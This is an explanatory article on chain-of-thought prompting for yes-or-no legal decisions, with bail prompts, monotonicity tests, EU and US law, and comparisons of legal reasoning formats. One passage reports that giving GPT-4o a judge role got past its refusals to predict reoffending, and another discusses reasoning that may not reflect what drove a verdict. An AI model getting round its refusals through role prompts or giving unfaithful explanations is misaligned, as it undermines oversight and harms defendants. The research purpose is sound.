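# Chain-of-thought prompting for yes-or-no legal decisions by language models

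## How a reasoned yes-or-no legal prompt works and why it is used

Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a prompt is the text a user or developer gives it to continue. In legal work the answer is often a single word, YES or NO, to a question such as whether to grant bail, whether a state has violated a treaty, or whether to affirm a decision on appeal. The reasoning text is the chain of thought, and the final YES or NO is the verdict. A verdict with no reasoning text before it is a direct answer.

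A robbery case in *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023) shows how asking for legal reasoning can change a model's answer. During an argument, A kicks B to the ground and takes B's phone, worth 840 yuan, by coercion. When the researchers asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, for only the judgment, it answered "theft and assault". The correct answer under Chinese law is robbery, so this amounts to a wrong NO to the question "Did A commit robbery?" The researchers then told the model that in a legal syllogism the major premise is the law, the minor premise is the facts and the conclusion is the judgment. The model wrote out the rule on robbery, listed the kick and the taking of the phone as facts under that rule, and concluded that A had committed robbery, which amounts to a YES.

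Reasoning before answering does not always help. When Jiang and Yang used the plainer instruction to think step by step, the model treated the kick as one step and the phone as another, and again concluded that the charges were theft and assault. Across 800 Chinese criminal cases, it named the right charge in 64.5% with direct answers, 58.75% with step-by-step reasoning and 68.5% with the syllogism. The researchers had picked eight common charges that the model already handled fairly well; on a much larger test set, its direct answers were right only about 30% of the time. These results are from an older model and do not predict how a current one would score.

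### How the reasoning reaches the verdict

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step it processes all the text so far, including the instructions, the case and what it has already written, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

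Reasoning can therefore influence the verdict only if it comes first. In the syllogism, the model had already written the rule on robbery when it reached its conclusion, so the rule could raise the probability of the word "robbery". If a prompt asks for "YES or NO, followed by an explanation", the model writes the verdict before any reasoning, then writes an explanation that depends on that verdict.

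A formula makes the dependence exact:

P(yes | case) = Σ_r P(r | case) × P(yes | case, r)

Here "case" is the whole prompt, r is one reasoning text the model might write, and the sum is over all such texts. P(r | case) is the probability that the model writes r, and P(yes | case, r) is the probability that it then answers YES.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model treats the kick and the taking as a single act in 60% of its answers and as two separate acts in the other 40%. After the first kind of reasoning it answers YES to robbery with probability 0.95, and after the second with probability 0.05. The overall probability of YES is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.59. In a single run, meaning one complete answer to one prompt, the model appears nearly certain because the reasoning it has already written largely determines the verdict. The verdict still varies by chance because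 the reasoning does, but this shows only when someone runs the same case many times.

Reasoning can also shift the overall probability of a yes. A prompt that asks for a direct answer is a different prompt, and the model's probability of yes under it might be 0.3 or 0.8; it need not be close to 0.59. It is also possible that what the reasoning says has no effect. If P(yes | case, r) is the same for every r, the verdict doesn't depend on what the model wrote. A later section discusses experiments on whether this happens in practice.

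The system prompt and the output length limit both affect a reasoned answer. The system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before the case, and it sets the model's role and the form of its answer. A developer can use it to tell the model to reason first and then put YES or NO on the last line, where a simple program can find it. Jiang and Yang similarly extracted verdicts from the last paragraph of the output. Their method failed with an older GPT-3 model, which wrote hundreds of irrelevant tokens about evidence, appeals and trial staff. An answer like that can reach the length limit before it names a charge, so a system that reasons first needs a limit high enough for it to finish.

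The other setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 to about 55% and 45%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the model writes the same reasoning every time, though commercial systems can still vary in practice. A low temperature makes a verdict easier to reproduce but doesn't make it more likely to be right. If the most probable reasoning is wrong, the model will repeat the error on every run, and the user will never see the alternatives.

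### From worked examples to reasoning models

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They showed a model a few sample problems with the steps written out, and the model then wrote out steps for a new problem. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt was enough to get the same behavior without samples. Both groups worked largely on problems such as school arithmetic, where each step is easy to check.

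Lawyers and computer scientists soon tried the technique on legal questions. According to Jiang and Yang, Trautmann and colleagues had asked models to answer only YES or NO on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the models had done better than random guessing. Yu and colleagues then tested models on legal entailment, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from given legal texts, and got their best accuracy with the step-by-step instruction.

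Since late 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model, developers have increasingly trained "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought without being instructed to. In training, developers give a model problems with checkable answers and adjust it so that chains of thought that end in correct answers become more likely. The trained model often writes its chain of thought in a part of the output that the user cannot see.

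A reasoning model may write several pages of hidden text before returning only the word NO. To get a true direct answer for comparison, a builder has to switch the reasoning off, if the provider allows it. Even when a system prompt asks for an analysis followed by a verdict, the model may settle on the verdict in its hidden text before it writes the visible analysis.

### Why builders ask for reasons first

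The main technical argument for chain-of-thought prompting is that it gives the model more computation before the verdict. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. If it answers directly, it has one step between the end of the case and the verdict. A 400-token chain of thought adds 400 steps, and the model can build on the intermediate results it has written down. This suits problems with several dependent steps, such as whether an appeal was in time and, if so, whether the ground of appeal succeeds. But the extra computation only helps if the model uses it for the right things, and the step-by-step instruction in Jiang and Yang's experiment lowered accuracy.

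Builders also want the model to consider every relevant factor. A bail decision may depend on the charge, the defendant's record, ties to the community and the risk to a witness, and a direct answer does not show whether the model weighed more than one of these. A prompt can require a sentence on each. But the model may then treat everything in the file as relevant, so it also needs a legal rule that determines the role of each factor. In one theft case, the step-by-step instruction led Jiang and Yang's model to list the theft, the defendant's surrender to the police and a letter of understanding from the victim. It then convicted the defendant of "theft and surrender". Surrender is not a crime, and a judge would normally consider it in sentencing.

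A chain of thought also leaves a record that someone can review. In a case of negligent injury, the model wrote as its major premise that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury, and so chose the wrong charge. A lawyer who reads that sentence can find the error at once, whereas the charge alone would show only that something had gone wrong. But readers can trust an explanation more than they should. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI works increased people's trust in AI-assisted rulings and made them less inclined to appeal against unfavourable ones. This is a benefit when the rulings are sound, but when they are not, it discourages the people best placed to expose the errors.

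The remaining motive is that courts are often legally required to give reasons for their decisions, and a developer may hope that the model's chain of thought will supply those reasons.

### What the law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts, as well as similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. Holistic AI's *Recital 61* gives the legislators' reasons, which are the risks of bias, error and opacity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which are not binding, interpret point 8(a) broadly. It covers systems that draft judgments, and a system can fall within it without recommending a decision. It does not cover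 a tool used by a party's own lawyer. A system used in bail decisions can also fall under point 6(d), which covers systems that assess a person's risk of reoffending, because the Commission counts criminal courts as law enforcement authorities for this purpose.

High-risk status brings duties on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For Annex III systems, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in service before that date stays outside the Act's high-risk regime unless its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, presumably including courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

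Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer (the body using the system) bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure (point 2). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Union or national law may restrict the right, and it applies only where Union law does not already provide it elsewhere. A court could meet this duty without disclosing any chain of thought, for example by explaining that the system had proposed refusing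 bail, what the judge did with the proposal and which considerations led to the decision.

It is debatable whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6(2), which classes Annex III systems as high-risk, has been postponed.

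Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them, at least for such decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile operator had turned away after an automated credit assessment. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the Court required a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that let the person understand which of their data the system had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor an account of every computational step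 is enough. The words "actually applied" make it harder to offer a chain of thought as the explanation, because a fluent text may describe a procedure that the model did not follow.

Directive (EU) 2016/680, not the GDPR, covers a criminal court's decision on bail. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless EU or national law authorises them with safeguards. Those safeguards must include at least a right to human intervention.

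In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. They impose no general duty to give reasons, and juries give none. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's own interest. The Supreme Court has required reasons from officials who end welfare benefits, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), and a written statement of the evidence and reasons when a state revokes parole, in *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972). By statute, federal pretrial detention orders must include written findings of fact and a written statement of reasons (18 U.S.C. § 3142(i)).

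The closest American precedent on algorithmic advice is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, but the score could not determine the sentence, and the judge had to explain the other factors that independently supported the sentence. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), draws from such cases the broader principle that a court's authority to bind the parties depends on case-specific reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. De Oliveira also argues that statistical systems produce only correlations. A chain of thought partly challenges this second argument because it discusses the facts of the individual case. It still doesn't meet the requirement for human reasons, since no judge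 wrote it, and a judge who adopts it has to be able to defend it without the model's help.

### Accuracy, consistency and faithfulness

These motives depend on different properties of a system, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one property for evidence of another. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer, which in most studies means the answer a real court gave. This standard is imperfect because courts make mistakes and reasonable judges differ.

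Consistency is how well a model's verdicts agree with each other, and it has two parts. The first is stability, the share of repeated runs on identical text that return the most common verdict. If seven out of ten runs return YES, stability is 70%. The second is logical consistency, which a model lacks if, for example, it answers YES to both "Should the court grant bail?" and "Should the court refuse bail?" A system that refuses bail to everyone is perfectly stable, but its accuracy is only the proportion of defendants to whom the courts refused bail.

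Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are those that produced the verdict, whether or not they are correct. In one robbery case, Jiang and Yang's model reached the right verdict but cited Article 266 of the Chinese Criminal Law instead of Article 263, the robbery provision. The verdict may have depended on a mistaken association between Article 266 and robbery, in which case the stated reason was faithful but false. Or the model may have classified the facts as robbery without relying on the article, and cited it only as a formality. The citation doesn't show which of these happened, and a correct citation wouldn't show whether the verdict depended on it either.

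Each property needs its own test. A builder measures accuracy by comparing verdicts with known outcomes. The builder can test stability by running the same case repeatedly, and logical consistency by asking a set of linked questions, without knowing the right answers. Testing faithfulness requires changing or removing a stated reason and checking whether the verdict changes.

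## A bail prompt taken line by line

Bail is the conditional release of an accused person before trial. Researchers often cannot tell whether a judge was right to refuse it, because a defendant in jail has almost no chance to miss a court date. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, examined 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. Nobody knows how many of the others would have appeared if released. Anyone testing a bail system's accuracy therefore has reliable outcomes only for released defendants.

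In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors that a tester can find without knowing the right answer. If a model refuses bail to a defendant but grants it to the same defendant with a longer criminal record, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. To run this test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, they wrote a seven-sentence system prompt that makes the model reason before giving its verdict.

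### The system prompt

The opening sentence gives the model the role of "an expert legal assistant for a judge". A role like this guards against refusals, since developers train many models to avoid decisions about a person's liberty. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict reoffending from a description and a photograph. GPT-4o refused in the vast majority of cases until they added a system prompt that gave it the role of a judge. Unlike the role of judge, the role of assistant may let the model leave the decision to someone else, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in some of its answers on bail.

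The second sentence tells the model to answer "decisively and truthfully", which discourages hedging, and to reason "solely from the information provided". The second requirement guards against invented facts, such as a claim that a young defendant has no job or few ties to the area when the file mentions neither. Read literally, it also rules out using the law of bail, which the prompt doesn't include. The model cannot fully comply because it has to draw on its training for the law. A builder could avoid this conflict by applying the restriction only to facts and supplying the law separately.

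The prompt then describes the task. The model is given an account of the defendant and the charges, and must decide whether to grant bail. This description keeps the model from answering a related question that an account of a crime could easily suggest, such as whether the defendant is guilty.

The fourth sentence requires YES or NO every time. This guards against answers that a program cannot act on, such as a balanced discussion with no conclusion, but it also forces the model to answer when the file contains too little information to support a decision.

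The fifth and sixth sentences put the reasoning before the verdict, so that the verdict can depend on it. The model must not answer "outright" and must first "consider multiple relevant factors". Requiring several factors guards against a decision based on the charge alone, but the prompt does not list the factors or give their weights. With a reasoning model, these two sentences would reliably control only the visible text.

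The final sentence requires the verdict to be on the last line, after the word "Answer" in square brackets. This guards against errors by the program that collects the verdicts. A chain of thought about bail is likely to contain phrases such as "no juvenile felony charges", and a program that searched the whole text for the word "no" would record a refusal of bail. If the marker is missing, the model may have reached the length limit before finishing, and the program can reject the run instead of guessing the verdict. Mallari and colleagues had no such marker and instead wrote a function that searched each response for many phrasings of yes, no and refusal.

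### The case template

The model receives the case as a short form. A program fills each slot, shown here in curly brackets, with an entry from the defendant's record. The right-hand column describes an invented defendant.

| Wording of the template | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| "The defendant is a {sex} aged {age}." | male, 24 |
| "They have been charged with {c_charge_desc}." | grand theft |
| "This crime is classified as a {c_charge_degree}." | felony |
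| "They have been convicted of {priors_count} prior crimes." | 2 |
| "{juv_fel_count} juvenile felony charges" | 0 |
| "{juv_misd_count} juvenile misdemeanor charges" | 1 |
| "Do you think this person should be released on bail?" | the same for every case |

A model might write that the felony charge and two convictions weigh against release, that the alleged offense was not violent, and that the juvenile record is minor. It would then put YES or NO on the marked last line. The prompt includes no worked example, so the model determines the length and structure of the reasoning.

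Most of this wording comes from research on reoffending. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid wrote the description for online workers and asked them whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They wanted to compare laypeople with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Mallari and colleagues recount that 400 workers each judged 50 defendants, another 400 did the same with the defendants' race included, and COMPAS was no more accurate than the workers. In a later experiment, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, participants also judged 50 defendants each, but they gave probabilities and earned a bonus for good estimates.

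Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues then gave the 2018 text to language models in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They put 50 solved examples before each case and took a direct answer by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Fluri and colleagues dropped the examples, added the system prompt and changed the last line from a question about future crime to one about bail.

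They kept the same facts. Age and criminal record are natural facts to list when predicting who will reoffend. A bail judge would usually also want to know whether the defendant has missed court dates before, has a home and family nearby, or has threatened a witness, and how strong the evidence is. The template has no slot for any of this, and the system prompt forbids the model from filling in missing facts.

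More reasoning cannot make up for missing facts. Steging and Zbiegień trained three kinds of statistical model to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court, using features such as age, criminal history, county and type of attorney. For defendants whose behavior after release was known, the models scored only about 10 to 11 on a scale from -100 to 100, where 0 is no better than chance. Those models had more information than the bail template provides and learned from tens of thousands of past cases.

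### What the prompt leaves out

The prompt's most important omission is the legal test. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. Many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. A model that follows the instruction to weigh "multiple relevant factors" would probably make the same mistake. The same reasoning could be proper in a jurisdiction with a broader test, but the prompt doesn't name a jurisdiction, so it leaves unclear which test applies.

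Even the word "bail" needs a definition, because it can mean either the harsher or the more lenient outcome. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge at a first hearing either releases the arrested person on a signature, with no deposit, or imposes cash bail. Bail is the harsher option there, but a YES to Fluri and colleagues' question is the lenient one. A model could answer NO on the grounds that a defendant should go free without bail, and the program would record a refusal to release.

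The prompt also omits the burden of proof, which determines which side has to prove its case and how convincingly. In American federal courts, a judge who detains someone as dangerous needs clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public (18 U.S.C. § 3142(f)). For flight risk, the prosecution generally has to show only that its claim is more likely than not to be true. Some serious charges create a presumption of detention, which the defendant has to rebut. These rules matter most when the file contains little information, as it does here. If the prosecution has to prove a risk and the file contains no evidence of it, the judge should release the defendant.

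Finally, the prompt doesn't specify how serious each kind of error is. Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging by Appearances?* that denying bail to someone who deserves it is worse than granting it to a criminal. A community worried about violent reoffending might disagree. Ben-Michael and colleagues make the choice explicit by assigning a numerical loss to each kind of error. They set the loss from a release that ends badly at 1, and users of the method can choose a higher or lower figure for unnecessary cash bail. Without such guidance, how the model weighs the two errors depends on its training.

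The following revision supplies the missing parts. It assumes a federal case in which the law allows the prosecution to seek detention but creates no presumption in favor of it. The revision is meant as an illustration and has not been tested.

> You assist a federal judge with decisions on release before trial. Take the facts only from the case file and the law only from this instruction. YES means release, with conditions if necessary. NO means detention until trial. The prosecution has the burden of proof. Answer NO only if the file establishes (a) by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions would reasonably protect other people, or (b) as more likely than not, that no conditions would reasonably ensure the defendant's return to court. If the file does not address a point, the prosecution has not proved it. If you are still in doubt, treat wrongful detention as twice as bad as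 wrongful release. First write one sentence each on the charge, the criminal record, past attendance at court, ties to the community and possible conditions of release. If the file has no information on one of these, write "not in the file". Then apply (a) and (b). Put only YES or NO on the last line, after the word VERDICT.

This prompt should lead to YES for the invented 24-year-old. Two convictions and a theft charge do not prove that no conditions would work, and the file has nothing on attendance or community ties. A model that followed the instruction faithfully would release most defendants described by the seven-fact template, because the template can rarely prove either point. A court that used such a prompt would need to supply much fuller files.

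The prompt's two-to-one weighting of errors is invented, and choosing the real one is a policy decision for a court or legislature. The weighting also overlaps with the burden of proof, which already favors release, so a builder who includes both should check that the model does not count the same concern twice.

There is some evidence that adding law to a prompt can make a model less accurate. In *IBPS*, Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) tested phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on bail cases from five Indian High Courts. Without special training, phi-4 had an accuracy of 0.47, which fell to 0.33 when the researchers added the text of the relevant statutes to the prompt. They suspect that the long, complex provisions distracted the model. Training phi-4 on both past cases and statutes raised accuracy to 0.79, but adding the statutes to the prompt as well lowered it to 0.73. Only a version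 trained on cases alone improved with the added text, from 0.65 to 0.71.

The revised prompt is less demanding than a bundle of statutes because it contains only one short test and instructions for applying it. A larger model may also handle legal text better than phi-4 did. Even so, a builder should compare the old and new prompts on the same cases before assuming that the added law helps.

### A worse record must not win release

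Fluri and colleagues applied their original prompt to records that the news organization ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS. The full collection has 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers created ten altered records, five less severe than the original and five more severe. They changed one or two randomly chosen entries from among the charge, the number of prior crimes, the juvenile misdemeanors and the juvenile felonies, and kept sex and age the same. A more severe copy of the invented defendant might have three prior convictions instead of two, and a less severe copy might face a misdemeanor charge.

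The researchers then used a monotonicity check, a test that a change in one direction never moves the answer the wrong way. If record x′ is worse than record x, the verdicts must satisfy

f(x′) ≤ f(x), where NO < UNDECIDED < YES.

A worse criminal record may leave the bail decision unchanged or make it harsher, but it must not lead to release. In one published example, the model refused bail to a suspect but would have approved it if the suspect had committed an additional crime.

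| Temperature | Suspects with a violation | Share of 1,560 | Outright YES/NO reversals | Violations involving UNDECIDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 5.00% | 10 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 1.35% | 2 | 19 |

Most of the violations involve an UNDECIDED answer, although the system prompt allows only YES or NO. This category includes answers in which the model left the decision to the judge. In a typical case, a suspect might receive NO with the original record and UNDECIDED with a worse one. The harm depends on how the system handles undecided answers, as discussed in a later section. Outright reversals are harder to excuse. They affected about 0.6% of suspects at temperature 0 and 0.1% at temperature 0.5, and Fluri and colleagues consider even one such case unacceptable in real use.

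The percentages are shares of suspects, not of comparisons. A suspect counts toward the 5% if any one of the ten altered records produces a violation, so the share of violations among all 15,600 comparisons could be as low as 0.5%. With twenty altered records per suspect, the researchers would probably have found violations for more people. A fair comparison of two systems on this check therefore requires the same number and kind of alterations for both.

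The rate was lower at the higher temperature, which is surprising because more randomness in the reasoning should cause more accidental flips. Fluri and colleagues do not explain this. They also report no repeated runs of identical bail records, so it is unclear how many violations came from the altered entry and how many from ordinary variation between runs. They made that comparison in the paper's forecasting tests, where randomness explained less than a fifth of the serious inconsistencies.

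Fluri and colleagues attribute the low overall rate to the small number of input features. With only a few facts, a model can apply a simple rule, and simple rules tend to be consistent. For example, a rule that refuses bail to anyone with three or more prior convictions always passes the monotonicity check. It may still be a bad rule, and they point out that consistent decisions are not necessarily legally correct.

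The explanation is plausible, and the same model was much less consistent on open-ended forecasting questions. But those questions differed from the bail cases in many ways besides the number of facts. A more direct test would be to add realistic details, such as employment or past attendance, to the bail files and see whether the violations increased. Simple rules are also used outside language models. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of human decisions at bail hearings, cites research in medicine and the military in which simple decision trees were about as accurate as more complex models.

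The check also assumes that a worse record never makes a defendant a better candidate for release. This is one reason Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead of reoffending. They thought it possible, though unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes one more would lower the true chance of another offense, but granting bail because of the extra crime would be plainly unfair. They also tried the original question about reoffending and saw similar inconsistencies. The assumption is less certain where the law considers only the risk of flight, because a defendant with three convictions may have attended all three trials, while a first-time defendant has no history of attendance. But the template does not mention attendance, so the model had no basis for treating the longer record as an advantage.

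The experiment's main limitation is that it had no direct-answer control. Every bail verdict came from a prompt that told the model to reason first. The 5% therefore measures inconsistency despite reasoning, and it doesn't show what the reasoning changed. Direct answers might have produced violations for 2% of the suspects, or for 15%. A control would have run the same records through the same model at the same temperature, with only the instruction to reason removed.

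### Later tests of bail and reoffending

The monotonicity check can miss a model that is consistently too harsh, and later studies suggest that this fault is common. Mallari and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo a version of the 2018 description, followed by the opening of an answer, which led the models to say yes or no without any reasoning. About 47.6% of the defendants had reoffended, and all three models predicted reoffending more often than that. The human workers and COMPAS stayed close to the true rate. The models' overall accuracy averaged less than two percentage points below that of COMPAS, so a builder who looked only at accuracy could have missed that the models were too harsh.

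The Dane County study found a similar tendency in decisions about bail itself. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the researchers gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the inputs to a standard risk score: age and nine factors about criminal history. They instructed it to choose cash bail if the risks of failure to appear, new crime and new violent crime were "too high". Llama 3 imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, and its rate of releases that ended badly was generally not significantly different. Because nobody can observe how people would have behaved under a different decision, the researchers calculated a range for each difference instead of a single figure. Their prompt was more specific than Fluri and colleagues' about what to weigh, but it left the model to decide what level of risk was too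 high.

Basu and colleagues tested four small models that accept both text and images, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, both from 2025. They paired Indian bail cases with unrelated photographs of prisoners from Illinois and asked the models for a yes or no. Accuracy, measured against the Indian courts' decisions, ranged from about 42% to 58%. Qwen2.5-VL's rate of denial among people who had been granted bail by the courts was about 0.97 times its rate among people who had been refused it. A ratio of 1 would mean that a denial carried no information about the court's decision.

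When asked to rate their confidence, the models answered "high" in about 68% of the wrongful denials. A system that sent only low-confidence cases to a human would have missed most of these errors. Adding three similar past cases to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy to 58% and InternVL3.5's to 65%. This contrasts with the effect of statutes on the untrained phi-4, so the value of extra legal material may depend on its form as well as on the model. The cases were machine translations from Hindi and the photographs were unrelated to them, so the exact scores are a poor guide to performance on real files.

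None of these later experiments isolates the effect of a chain of thought on bail verdicts. They also rely on small or older models, and there seem to be no comparable results for the large reasoning models of 2026. A builder can fill part of this gap at modest cost. Fluri and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $2,000 for their bail and forecasting experiments combined, and the monotonicity check needs only records and a program to alter them, not court outcomes.

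## Choosing the form of the legal reasoning

The bail prompt told the model to reason before giving its verdict but didn't specify a form. Researchers have mostly tested four forms. The first two, which appeared earlier, are free step-by-step reasoning and the legal syllogism, which goes from the law to the facts to the judgment. The third is IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), which law schools teach. The fourth is element-by-element analysis, in which the model splits the rule into conditions, which lawyers call elements, decides whether each is met, and combines the answers with AND and OR.

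### One case in four forms

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Logic*, tested models on a simplified version of the American rule. A state's court has jurisdiction if the defendant has a permanent home (domicile) there. It also has jurisdiction if the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state and the claim arises from those contacts. With D for domicile, C for contacts and N for the link between the contacts and the claim, the rule is:

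J = D OR (C AND N)

Suppose Nora lives in Ohio and tunes pianos. Every month she drives to Michigan to work for regular customers. On holiday in Kentucky, she backs her car into Omar, who lives in Michigan, and he sues her in Michigan for his injuries. Does the Michigan court have personal jurisdiction over Nora?

In a free chain, the model might write that Nora lives in Ohio but works in Michigan every month, that she has therefore chosen to do business there, and that the answer is YES. The facts are right and the text sounds like legal reasoning, but the model has skipped N. The accident had nothing to do with tuning pianos in Michigan, so the correct answer is NO. Servantez and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-4. In one chain, the model denied jurisdiction because the defendant planned to move to New York, although future residence is not an element of the rule. When a different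 prompt asked GPT-4 to write its own sub-questions, the model left out the one about contacts.

A syllogism would begin with the full rule as its major premise. The minor premise would be that Nora lives in Ohio, works in Michigan and injured Omar in Kentucky, and the conclusion would be NO. Writing out the rule makes N harder to overlook. But the model can still put all the facts into one sentence and conclude without matching those facts to the three elements.

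With IRAC, the model first has to identify the issue. The analysis will probably go well if it writes "Does Omar's claim arise from Nora's work in Michigan?", but if it writes "Does Nora have sufficient contacts with Michigan?", it may apply the rule carefully to the wrong question and answer YES.

The element-by-element form requires a separate answer for each of the three elements. Here D is false, C is true and N is false, so the expression becomes false OR (true AND false), which is false, and the verdict is NO. In this form, a missing element leaves a blank that a program can detect.

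One risk of this form is that a model might write the rule incorrectly, for example as (D OR C) AND N. That version gives the right answer for Nora, but it would wrongly reject jurisdiction over a Michigan resident sued in Michigan over the Kentucky accident. GPT-4 made a similar error in one of Servantez and colleagues' examples. It correctly found that the defendant lived in the state, which was enough for jurisdiction, but still answered no.

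Errors in the sub-answers can also add up. Suppose that each sub-answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The model reaches NO for Nora only if it gets D right and doesn't answer yes to both C and N, which has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.1), or about 82%. A model that judged the whole case correctly 85% of the time would do better without the split.

### Tests on models from before 2025

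Much of the evidence on forms of legal reasoning comes from COLIEE, an annual competition in processing legal texts. In one of its tasks, a system receives articles of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement from the bar exam. The system answers YES if the articles support the statement and NO if they contradict it.

Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2023), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, gave GPT-3.5 these questions with a one-line instruction naming a form, such as "Issue, rule, application, conclusion" (IRAC). IRAC beat the step-by-step instruction on only one of the two test sets. On 81 questions from 2021, IRAC scored 75.3% and the step-by-step instruction 72.8%, a difference of two questions. A longer legal form that included counterarguments reached 80.2%. On 109 questions from 2022, the step-by-step instruction scored 75.2%, higher than IRAC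 (70.6%) and the other legal forms in the study, nine in all.

The legal syllogism has a similarly mixed record. In the 800 Chinese criminal cases, it was four points more accurate than direct answers overall, but accuracy rose from 41% to 45% on robbery and fell from 94% to 91% on intentional injury. With an older GPT-3 model, Jiang and Yang recorded about 49% for step-by-step reasoning and 40% for the syllogism, but the model's output was too unstable for exact scores. Their syllogism prompt doesn't supply the law that serves as the major premise, so the model has to recall it from its training.

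Servantez and colleagues compared all four forms on three rules from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The rules were personal jurisdiction; diversity jurisdiction, which lets a federal court hear a dispute between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake; and the "J.Crew blocker", a loan clause that stops a borrower from moving intellectual property out of its lenders' reach. Chain of Logic, their element-by-element method, has the model label the inputs, list the elements, write the logical expression, answer each element, insert the answers into the expression and work out the result.

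| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rule, facts and question | 76.3% | 90.4% | 75.4% |
| Free chain of thought | 70.1% | 89.1% | 69.4% |
| Legal syllogism | 75.5% | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| IRAC | 57.2% | 90.6% | 69.0% |
| Chain of Logic | 87.0% | 92.3% | 79.3% |

On average, Chain of Logic did best, and the other three forms (free chain, syllogism and IRAC) did worse than using no form. The comparison is uneven, because the free chain and Chain of Logic prompts each included a worked example from a different rule, and the syllogism and IRAC prompts had none. Chain of Logic's lead with GPT-4 was also small. On personal jurisdiction it scored 90% and IRAC scored 86%, a difference of two cases out of 50.

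*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested step-by-step reasoning on tax law, which consists largely of definitions and conditions. It used SARA, a set of invented taxpayer cases governed by nine sections of the US tax code. GPT-3 received the relevant section and had to decide whether a statement about a taxpayer followed. It got 71 of 100 cases right when it wasn't asked to reason, and 65 when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". When the prompt also contained four similar solved cases, the same instruction raised the score from 48 to 60. With ten examples that included human-written reasoning, GPT-3 scored only 57. The margin of error was about eight points either way, so the drop from 71 to 65 could be chance.

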